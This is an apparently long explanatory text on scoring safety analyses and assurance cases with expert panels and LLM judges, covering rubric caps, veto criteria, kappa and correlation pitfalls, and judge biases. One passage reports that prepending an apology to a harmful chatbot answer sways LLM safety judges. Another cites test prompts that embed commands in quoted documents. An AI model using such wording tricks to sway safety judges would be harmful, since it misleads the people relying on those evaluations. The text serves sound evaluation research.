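The main example is a pre-operative assessment for a patient who has taken bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. The high oxygen levels that are normal under anaesthesia can then cause fatal damage. An assessment that described the patient's heart, kidneys and airway perfectly but omitted the bleomycin would lose very little credit on a rubric that weights every risk equally.

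Clegg and colleagues, who are mostly at the University of York, built a demonstration system to examine this problem. One LLM agent writes the anaesthetist's risk assessment, others write assessments as specialists, and an LLM judge scores how well the anaesthetist's matches each specialist's. The score has five weighted parts. The part for critical items can reach at most 40% of its value after one major omission and 20% after several. The table shows the highest possible scores if a specialist lists ten risks and the anaesthetist does everything right except for omitting one or two critical ones:

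| Part of the score | Weight | One major omission | Two major omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the specialist's risks | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Critical items | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Correct and specific statements | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Order of priority | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Recommended actions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 70 |

Both totals fall within the "medium" grade (70 to 89), even though the patient could die. The weights alone are not enough, so Clegg and colleagues added a second limit. Any major omission caps the total at 69, a "low" grade, and a person has to review the case.

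### Medians, minimums and vetoes

Researchers can summarise a panel's scores with a measure that is more sensitive to serious faults than the mean, such as the minimum. Four engineers scored one HARA at 82, 80, 78 and 75, while a fifth gave it 40 for omitting unintended braking. The mean is 71, the median is 78 and the minimum is 40.

The median protects well against slips. If the fifth engineer had read the scale backwards, 78 would be the best summary of the panel's opinion. But the median hides a justified warning just as thoroughly, and here it hides the only score that reflects the missing hazard. For safety documents, losing such a warning is probably worse than letting a slip distort the score. Averages over several LLM judges can also hide a lone objection.

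The minimum preserves the warning, but it depends heavily on the strictest member of the panel. It also tends to fall as the panel grows, because a larger set of scores is likely to include more extreme ones. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 and nothing is wrong with the HARA, the lowest of three scores is on average about 8 points below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 15 points below. Minimums from panels of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

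Taking the minimum across criteria works better. The panel averages its scores for each criterion, and the lowest average becomes the result. A HARA that averages 95 for layout and 30 for hazard coverage gets 30, and adding raters makes that figure more precise instead of pushing it down. However, this works only if most raters notice the gap in coverage.

Under a veto criterion, a panel can reject a document for a fault that only one rater noticed. Before scoring, the researchers list the faults that make a document unacceptable whatever its other merits, such as omitting a hazard that the panel considers essential. If any rater reports one of these faults, the others check whether the document has it. The researchers publish the share of vetoed documents next to the mean score. In the example, the fifth engineer's objection would lead to a veto, and the 78 and the 71 would matter little.

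The list of veto criteria should be short. Clegg and colleagues, who call these criteria quality gates, found that a minimal list greatly helped their specialist agents write consistent assessments. They also point out that the limit on the total score fails if the anaesthetist and the specialist miss the same risk. An expert panel has the same weakness.

Veto criteria also change how many outputs a study needs. If none of five HARAs has a fatal fault, the system's true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 faultless HARAs the upper limit is 14%, and with 60 it is 5%. More raters make the panel less likely to overlook a fault, but they don't lower these limits. Comparing two systems takes even more outputs. If the panel vetoes three of A's 20 HARAs and none of B's 20, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23 in Fisher's exact test).

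## How an LLM judge produces a score and where it errs

The quality of an LLM judge's scores depends on the prompt as well as the model. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a judge as one model combined with one prompt. In their tests, most of the larger models judged best with long prompts that explained the steps, while most of the smaller ones did better with short prompts.

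### From a document to a number

Suppose a judge has to score an AEB system's HARA, and the HARA omits unintended braking. The prompt contains the HARA, a description of the vehicle, the roads and the driver's role, and a rubric. It may also contain an expert's HARA for comparison. It ends with instructions to give a reason and a score for each criterion, in a fixed format that a script can read. Biskupski and Kleber found that asking for the verdict before the explanation gave slightly worse results on average.

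The researchers run the prompt several times and average the scores. With invented scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, the result might look like this:

| Criterion | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and traceability | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons for the severity, exposure and controllability ratings | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety goals | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coverage of hazardous events | 2 | 3 | 2 |
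| Average | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

The final score is 3.83, which hides the low scores for coverage.

Some errors arise before the scores are averaged. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 models and found that several answered "somewhat similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" or "not similar". Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket, which can stop a script from reading the answer. Dropping these malformed answers can bias the average, because they are not a random sample. With the step-by-step prompt, for example, the smaller models returned correctly formatted answers for only 74 to 85% of the entries in the most complicated dataset.

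An LLM judge's score can also contradict its written reasons. In preliminary tests for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave a score that did not fit its written reasoning. The researchers did not see this in Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and used Opus 4.5 for that benchmark instead. It therefore makes sense to read a sample of the reasons before trusting the scores. Having a model check its own verdict is less promising, since nearly all combinations of model and prompt got worse when Biskupski and Kleber tried it.

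### Rubric, reference or pairwise choice

Researchers can ask for a judgement in three ways, which suit different faults:

| Method | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by rubric alone | Empty fields, ratings without reasons, an ASIL that contradicts the lookup table | The judge has to think of missing hazards unaided |
| Reference-anchored judging | Anything in the expert's analysis that the draft lacks | Valid differences can count as errors |
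| Pairwise choice | Which of two drafts is better, even if the difference is small | The better draft may still be unacceptable |

A reference would help most with the HARA above. If the expert's version lists unintended braking, the judge only has to compare two lists. But a reference can also lead the judge to penalise a good answer. Suppose the expert rated the controllability of unintended braking on a motorway as C3, and the draft gives sound reasons for C2. A judge told to look for deviations will mark the draft down, although competent engineers disagree about this rating. It may also mark down a draft that splits one hazardous event into two, or includes a real hazard the expert overlooked.

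Researchers can reduce this problem by telling the judge to sort the differences between the draft and the reference into omissions, contradictions and additions, and to deduct points for a contradiction only if the draft's reasons are unsound. They can also replace a single rating in the reference with the range the experts consider defensible.

Pairwise choice avoids the question of what a score of 80 means, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that forcing a judge to pick a winner can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality. The judge has to pick one even when two HARAs are equally good, so judges should be allowed to declare a tie. The order of the documents also affects the judge's choice, so careful researchers present each pair in both orders.

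### 960 reviews of four assurance cases

Yu and colleagues tested LLM judges on four published assurance cases written by people. Three were safety cases for a lane management system, an infusion pump and the trajectory prediction of the Baidu Apollo automated driving system. The fourth was a security case for an instant messaging server. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which now have much stronger successors.

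Engineers often draw assurance cases as trees in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Yu and colleagues converted the trees into structured text and took four review criteria from the GSN standard:

- Argument comprehension: can a reader follow each claim to its evidence?
- Well-formedness: are there structural errors, such as circular arguments or claims without support?
- Expressive sufficiency: is the argument complete and unambiguous?
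- Argument criticism and defeat: is the argument convincing, and what could undermine it?

The study also compared three prompting strategies. The zero-shot prompt explained the notation and the criterion. The second prompt added step-by-step instructions for finding an issue, describing it and suggesting a remedy. The third, one-shot prompt also included another assurance case with a finished manual review as an example. Four models, four cases, four criteria and three prompts make 192 combinations, and five runs of each produced 960 reviews.

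In each review, the model rated the assurance case from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally flawed). The average rating over all cases, criteria and prompts was 2.96 for GPT-4o, 2.99 for GPT-4.1, 3.15 for Gemini and 3.52 for DeepSeek-R1. All four models thus seem to rate these cases as middling in quality.

The four models agreed on individual ratings about as often as they would by chance. Yu and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for each criterion and prompt. The 12 values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative.

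### How similar averages can hide disagreement

Similar averages and a kappa of zero are compatible, as four invented assurance cases show:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The judges agree on two of the four cases, or 50%. Each gives 2 to half the cases and 4 to the other half, so the agreement expected by chance is also 50%, and kappa is 0. If Judge B had instead given 4, 4, 2 and 2, both averages would still be 3, but the judges would disagree on every case and kappa would be −1.

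Kappa can also be low when judges agree most of the time, if most of their ratings are the same. Suppose two judges rate 20 documents, and each gives a 3 to 19 of them and a 4 to one, but they choose different documents for the 4. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90%. But because almost every rating is a 3, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about −0.05.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the low values that the models interpret quality differently. This may well be true, but clustered ratings could account for part of the result. They write that all the models consistently gave a 2 or a 3, although DeepSeek-R1's averages of up to 3.75 mean it must also have given higher ratings. With only four assurance cases, there may also have been few real differences in quality to agree on. Fleiss' kappa also treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as being as serious as one between 1 and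 5. A count of how often each model gave each rating would have helped to separate these explanations.

### What a human reader thought of the reviews

In this study, humans rated the models' reviews, not the assurance cases. Two co-authors first rated a random sample separately and agreed on guidelines. One of them then rated all 960 reviews alone, so nobody can tell how much the scores depend on that person's taste.

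The co-author scored each review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. A low score for coherence meant that the review contained few invented or nonsensical statements. The averages for the one-shot prompt were:

| Judge | Its rating of the cases | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
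| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The LLM reviews were much more informative than useful, because some of the faults they described in detail did not matter or did not exist. For example, they often listed documents mentioned in an assurance case as missing, when the researchers hadn't included them in the prompt. An engineer with access to those documents would have to read each of these objections and discard it.

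The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. The models averaged 2.9 to 3.6 across the three scales with the zero-shot prompt and 1.9 to 2.5 with the one-shot prompt. Without detailed instructions, they tended to give advice vague enough to fit almost any assurance case.

The infusion pump's safety case claims that the system mitigates overinfusion, but gives no argument or evidence for this claim, which is labelled G3. DeepSeek-R1 found the gap and suggested filling it with test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini also found the gap, but wrongly reported that a second claim labelled G3, about underinfusion, lacked support too.

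GPT-4.1 found all the duplicate labels in one of its reviews, but no model did so consistently, although a short script could.

DeepSeek-R1 was the harshest judge and also wrote the reviews that the co-author liked best. This doesn't show that its ratings are more accurate, since no expert rated the assurance cases on the same scale. The co-author may have preferred its reviews just because a judge that finds more faults has more to write about.

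### Sensitivity to superficial wording

Judges can also react to wording that has nothing to do with quality. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured this in 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models compared the safety of chatbot answers, such as replies to requests for misinformation, and did not assess engineering documents.

In one test, LLM judges compared the safety of two answers that differed only superficially, such as by an apology at the start of one. The apologetic copy said that the chatbot was sorry and could not respond, then gave the same harmful answer in full. The judges should have declared a tie, but most favoured the apologetic copy. The effect was largest for GPT-4 Turbo, where the share of comparisons won by the apologetic copy exceeded the share won by the original by up to 98 percentage points.

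The two versions were otherwise identical, so a judge that didn't declare a tie could base its choice only on the apology. In a second, more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different chatbots, and the researchers added the apology to all the answers from one of them. That chatbot's win rate rose by up to 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse many rankings. Changing the order of the answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

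Other changes mattered less or had the opposite of the expected effect. More verbose wording with the same meaning moved the win rate by at most about 2 points, and adding a made-up source lowered it by up to 8 points. It is therefore hard to predict how a judge would react to a HARA that opens with "This analysis takes a conservative approach throughout". To find out, researchers would have to add the sentence to some of the HARAs and score them again.

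A judge's agreement with people was a poor predictor of this weakness. Llama 3 70B matched the human verdicts 71% of the time, the best result for a single model, but it strongly favoured apologetic copies. Command R Plus matched them only 62% of the time, but the apology barely affected its verdicts. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human verdicts by favouring apologies instead of assessing safety.

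### What a jury of models can repair

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined several models into juries that decided by majority vote. For the most successful jury, they chose Command R Plus because it resisted most of the superficial changes, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B because they agreed well with people and favoured opposite answer positions. This jury was much less sensitive to superficial changes than most single judges, but the apology and the order of the answers still affected it.

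Opposite biases can cancel out in a majority vote, but only one of the 11 models was clearly biased against apologies, so a jury drawn from the others would mostly share the same bias.

The juries did little to improve agreement with people. A jury of the smaller models reached 70%, slightly more than its best member. A jury of the larger models reached 71%, the same as Llama 3 70B alone. A jury is still useful if researchers don't know in advance which model is the best judge.

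### When a model judges its own work

A judge may also be biased when it wrote one of the documents, as GPT-4o did in the Aegis study. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. All three favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 also distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy.

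Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to test whether recognition causes the preference. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. The researchers treat this as evidence of a causal link, but not proof.

A strong model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. They looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, it was right about 97% of the time. In the small share of pairs where its own solution was wrong, it still chose that solution 86% of the time.

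Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the substitute. Only the difference between this rate and the rate for the judge's own wrong answers counts as self-preference.

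With this control, only 10.4% of the self-preference remained in repeats of four earlier studies. In the repeat of the news-summary study, the effect disappeared for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though with as few as 59 examples. But on one set of factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B still chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with others of about equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others, and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. It chose its own answer in both presentation orders only 19% of the time, compared with 42% for comparable answers by other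 models.

However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which answers were of equal quality. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would appear to underrate its own work even when it judged that work accurately. Yang and colleagues checked the method against three human experts on difficult pairs, and the results matched in about 80% of cases. They also found that having the judge choose a separate winner for accuracy, depth and three other qualities reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

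A detailed rubric also reduces self-preference but does not eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found much less self-preference with yes-or-no criteria than with pairwise choice, but some remained even when a program could check the answers. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mistakenly pass code that had failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, GPT-5 wrongly passed at most about 5% of the failures in unrelated models' code.

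One plausible reason is that the misunderstanding that caused the error also prevents the judge from detecting it. Similarly, a model that left unintended braking out of a HARA may miss that omission when judging a HARA, whether or not it recognises the document as its own.

On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted the scores of some models by up to 10 points. In a separate test on following instructions, a jury of models from five families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Chen and colleagues found that having the judge reason before giving its verdict helped, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results once they added their control. For comparing HARAs, the safest judge is probably one unrelated to any of the systems that wrote them.

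### Consistent judges can be consistently wrong

Researchers often run a judge several times and report how well the results match. Biskupski and Kleber did this with 12 models and found at least 95.5% agreement over five runs, but they deliberately did not assess whether the verdicts were right. A judge that gave every HARA 70 points would be perfectly consistent, but its scores would be useless because they wouldn't separate good analyses from bad ones.

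*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small models. Llama-3-8B repeated its score exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but Llama's scores were further from the human ratings. For answers to mathematics questions, Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the human ratings, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's.

Some newer models are very consistent, even on hard material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons. Average consistency between runs fell from 0.943 to 0.911, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.98 on both. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the typical judge's verdict in 9% of cases on the easier set and 17% on the harder one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reversed their verdicts less often on the harder set than on the easier one.

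More runs make a verdict more stable. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?*, it takes 11 runs on average for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs. But those 50 runs come from the same judge, so extra runs only give a better estimate of that judge's usual verdict.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The model's verdict changed between runs on only about 3% of the criteria in one dataset, and in every such case the average probability was between 40 and 60%. A HARA whose verdict keeps changing is therefore a good candidate for expert review, though one with a stable verdict may need it too.

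To check whether a judge is right, researchers need a reference, such as expert scores or faults they have planted. *Judge Reliability Harness* uses artificial answers with a known correct score and counts how often the judge gives that score. For a HARA, researchers could take a good analysis, delete the hazard of unintended braking and check whether the coverage score falls. If the score does not fall in any of five runs, the judge has missed the omission every time.

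## How judge scores are compared with a panel average

Once a panel has scored a set of documents, researchers can have the judge score the same set and calculate how well the two sets of scores match. They can use several measures for this, and a judge can do perfectly on one and badly on another.

### Six measures on one small table

Suppose a panel and two LLM judges have scored the same six HARAs out of 100. The company rejects a HARA below 55 points, sends it back for revision from 55 to 69, and accepts it from 70. All the scores are invented:

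| HARA | Panel average | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 52 | 67 | 42 |
| 3 | 58 | 73 | 66 |
| 4 | 64 | 79 | 56 |
| 5 | 70 | 85 | 68 |
| 6 | 76 | 91 | 78 |

Judge A ranks the HARAs in the same order as the panel but scores each one 15 points higher. Judge B's scores match the panel's on average, but it reverses the order of HARAs 1 and 2, and of HARAs 3 and 4.

| Measure | What it describes | Judge A | Judge B |
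|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How often judge and panel reach the same verdict (reject, revise or accept) | 33% | 83% |
| Weighted kappa | Agreement on verdicts beyond chance, with larger penalties for larger disagreements | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spearman correlation | The Pearson correlation of the ranks | 1.00 | 0.89 |
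| Kendall correlation | The share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Mean difference | The judge's average minus the panel's | +15 | 0 |

Kendall's measure is the easiest to check by hand. Six HARAs form 15 pairs, and Judge B ranks 13 of them in the same order as the panel and 2 in the opposite order, so the correlation is (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73.

Weighted kappa, with the usual quadratic weights, gives a one-step disagreement (reject against revise) a penalty of 1 and a two-step disagreement a penalty of 4. Judge A is one step too generous on four of the six HARAs, so its average penalty is 4/6, or 0.67. Pairing each of its verdicts with every panel verdict gives the average penalty expected by chance, 1.33. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.67 / 1.33 = 0.50. If the two-step penalty were 2 instead of 4, kappa would be 0.25, and without any weights it would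 be 0. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state the weights.

Judge A would be fine for choosing the best of the six HARAs, but it would accept four of them, while the panel accepts two, and it would reject none. Subtracting 15 points from each of its scores would fix this completely. Judge B's errors can't be corrected so simply. They range up to 10 points in both directions and cancel out to a mean difference of 0, so it helps to also report their average size, which is 6.7 points here.

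Real judges can have the same problem as Judge A. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria. For justification quality, the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the managers' mean scores, but the judge averaged 3.30 and the managers 4.45. Over all four criteria, only 57.5% of the judge's scores were within one point of the managers' mean.

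Ozturk Birim and colleagues defend rank correlation because a judge and a human panel may use the scale differently. That is reasonable for their purpose of comparing decisions made with more and less information.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately. In the 13 studies it examined, correlations between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A correlation of 0.69 doesn't show whether a judge would pass the same documents as the experts.

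### Single outputs and whole systems

A judge's average score for a drafting system is usually more accurate than its score for a single HARA, because random errors largely cancel out in an average, though a bias towards one system does not. A company choosing between drafting systems only needs accurate averages, but an engineer deciding whether to use a particular HARA needs an accurate score for that HARA.

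A high correlation across all outputs can also come entirely from differences between systems. Suppose the panel's scores average 45 for one system's HARAs and 85 for another's, with a standard deviation of 5 within each system. A judge that identifies the system from the layout and gives every HARA that system's average would have a correlation of 0.97 with the panel, even though it would give a system's best and worst HARAs the same score. Calculating the correlation separately within each system would reveal this.

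Before comparing rankings, researchers should check whether the human scores distinguish the systems. Narayanan (2026) did this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* for SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems and rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. On average, the identity of the system explained 26.5% of the variance in the experts' scores but only about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' scores, roughly what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article instead. A ranking of the 16 systems from their scores would be mostly noise, so a judge's failure to match it would be weak evidence against the judge.

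For the largest judge in the study, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 39.5%, so this judge separated the systems more sharply than the experts did. Sharper separation is not necessarily better here, since the judge's scores also depended on the length of the summaries. But the figure was still 36.9% after Narayanan removed the effect of length.

Researchers often compare only a few systems, which makes a matching ranking weak evidence that a judge agrees with the panel. Four systems can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, so two random rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. With three systems, such as the three versions of Aegis, the chance is 1 in 6. The chance that two random rankings of four systems agree on the best one is 1 in 4.

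A chance match becomes more likely if the researchers try several judges or prompts and report only the one that matched the panel. With ten unrelated random rankings of four systems, the chance that at least one matches the panel's is 35%. Even a match that isn't due to chance may be too easy to achieve to mean much. If the better systems also write longer HARAs, ranking them by word count would produce the right order.

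In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges and medical specialists compared the same blinded answers. They generally agreed on the best system but differed considerably on the other ranks. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.067 for a jury of several models. The judges also reported larger gaps between systems than the specialists did.

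### When a constant answer does almost as well

Suppose 90 of 100 HARAs include unintended braking. A judge that always answers "included", without reading any of them, would agree with a perfect expert on 90% of them. The share of the most common answer is called the base rate, and percentage agreement means little unless you know it.

Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, reports a small pilot in which this mattered. Three language models each answered 18 prompts with confusing instructions, such as a command inside a quoted document. Reynolds labelled the 54 answers, and an LLM judge, GLM-4.7 Flash, labelled them too. The table compares the judge with a constant answer, meaning the most common label every time:

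| Question | Judge's agreement | Constant answer | Kappa | Less common cases the judge found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer complete the task? | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 violations |
| Did it pose a safety risk? | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 risks |
| Did the model refuse? | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 refusals |

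The judge would have agreed with Reynolds more often on safety risk if it had reported no risk every time. It scored 88.9% on policy compliance even though it missed more than half of the violations.

A judge that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, which makes kappa a better guide than percentage agreement. But kappa is imprecise when one answer is rare. For the first three questions, the 95% confidence intervals all included 0, and the high kappa for refusals is based on only two refusals. The number of rare cases the judge found is therefore worth reporting, especially in safety work, where those cases are usually the ones that matter.

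The pilot is too small to show much about LLM judges in general, and all the reference labels come from one person, who also wrote the prompts. Some conditions favoured the judge, though. It was given a description of the correct behaviour for each prompt, and 18 of the answers were its own. Reynolds then repeated the test with other judges. The best, Mistral Small, reached 77.8% on task completion, clearly above the constant answer, but it never used the label "partial success".

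Researchers can reduce the problem when they choose what to compare. Singh and colleagues removed redundant passing checks from high-scoring tasks to keep a balance of passes and failures. Their automated grader agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91, so the base rate explains little of the agreement.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took another approach to rare features when they studied emotional support from a language model. Some behaviours were too uncommon for a stable weighted kappa, so they had raters first decide whether a behaviour was present and only then rate its severity. For a HARA, raters could similarly decide whether an essential hazard is missing before they score how serious the gap is. If a judge disagrees with the panel, the researchers can then tell whether it missed the gap or rated it as less serious.

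### Why a judge can agree with the panel more than experts agree with each other

Researchers sometimes report that their judge correlates more strongly with the panel average than two experts typically do with each other. This does not show that the judge is better than an expert, because an average of many experts' scores contains less random variation than one expert's scores. Almost anyone who shares the experts' general opinion will therefore correlate better with the average than with a single expert.

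The size of this effect follows from a simple model in which each expert's scores have a variance of 1 and any two experts' scores correlate at *r*. Each score is then the sum of a shared part with variance *r*, which reflects what the experts agree on, and a personal part with variance 1 − *r*, which is independent of the other experts' personal parts.

When researchers average the scores of *k* experts, the variance of the shared part stays at *r*, while the variance of the personal parts shrinks to (1 − *r*) / *k*. The variance of the panel average is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*.

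Now add a judge that is exactly as good as one more expert. Its scores contain the same shared part and a personal part of their own, so their covariance with the panel average is *r*. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The judge's standard deviation is 1, so the correlation is

*r* / √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*).

If experts correlate with each other at 0.40, a judge no better than any one of them would correlate with the average of a 16-member panel at 0.40 / √(0.40 + 0.60 / 16) = 0.60. The judge therefore seems to agree with the experts far better than they agree with each other.

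A perfect judge, whose scores contain only the shared part, would have a correlation of √*r* / √(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*). This is also the square root of the panel's reliability from the Spearman-Brown formula. For *r* = 0.40, the two kinds of judge compare as follows:

| Experts in the panel | Judge as good as one expert | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
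| 16 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Correlations from panels of different sizes are not directly comparable. A correlation of 0.60 between a judge's scores and the panel average would be quite good with a panel of three, but no better than an ordinary expert's with a panel of 16.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation of 0.158 between pairs of their 16 managers, and a correlation of 0.715 between the judge and the managers' mean. They used 0.158 as the benchmark and concluded that the judge had substantially exceeded it. But with 16 raters and *r* = 0.158, a judge that agreed with individual managers only as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.34 with their mean.

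The judge's 0.715 is still well above 0.34, so the judge may have followed the managers' shared opinion better than a typical manager did. But its advantage is smaller than it looked, and uncertain because the panel rated only ten decisions. The 0.34 is also approximate, since the formula assumes Pearson correlations and raters of equal quality.

Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained raters and two LLM judges score the same 60 responses for three behaviours. One behaviour was endorsing, which meant agreeing with the user's view of who was to blame. On endorsing, the raters had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 with each other, while the judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the raters' mean. Chi and colleagues warn readers not to take the higher figures as a sign that the judges outperformed the raters, because averaging removes some of each rater's individual variation.

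The results for soothing (comforting the user) are easier to interpret. The two raters had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, while the judges' kappas with the raters' mean were only 0.67 and 0.72. Averaging the raters' scores should have raised the judges' kappas, so these lower figures suggest that the judges were worse at recognising soothing than a second trained rater.

### One expert against the others

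A fairer comparison leaves out one expert, averages the other experts' scores, and correlates both the left-out expert's scores and the judge's scores with that average. This is repeated for every expert, and the correlations are averaged separately for the experts and the judge.

Narayanan calculated such a benchmark for SummEval. On average, one expert's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the mean of the other two experts' scores, and the largest judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the mean of all three. The judge did as well as an expert on relevance (0.59 for both) but much worse on factual consistency (0.61 against 0.93). The judge had a slight advantage because an average of three experts is less noisy than an average of two, but the experts also had an advantage because they had seen each other's first scores before giving their final ones.

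The choice of panel mattered more than either of these details. The same judge's scores correlated at only 0.04 with the crowdworkers' mean. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since one crowdworker's scores typically correlated at 0.62 with the mean of the others. The experts' mean predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, so the experts and crowdworkers had apparently rated different things. A leave-one-out comparison shows whether a judge resembles the members of one panel, but not whether that panel is measuring the right thing.

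One other fair comparison uses agreement with individual experts. In GDPval, the automated grader agreed with individual experts 66% of the time, and other experts did so 71% of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge and five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports. The judge matched an individual expert's verdict 68% of the time, slightly more often than two experts matched each other, and matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. The 68% is the figure to compare with the experts' agreement with each other. With only ten pairs, its confidence interval is 54 to 80%.

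Researchers can also replace one member of the panel with the judge and see whether agreement falls. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with ratings of literature surveys. Fleiss' kappa was 0.658 for the human panel, 0.640 with the judge in place of one person, and 0.246 with random ratings in that person's place. Finally, researchers can check whether the judge matches the panel as closely as a second human panel does. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models matched the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, though the second panel scored only 30 cases and the jury scored 300.

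### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons says how close to an expert is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out idea into a test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three human raters and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 documents. For a panel that scores HARAs, it works like this:

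1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each HARA, calculate how far the judge's score is from the remaining experts' scores, and how far the omitted expert's score is from them. The distance is the root mean square of the differences.
3. Count the share of HARAs on which the judge is at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
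4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

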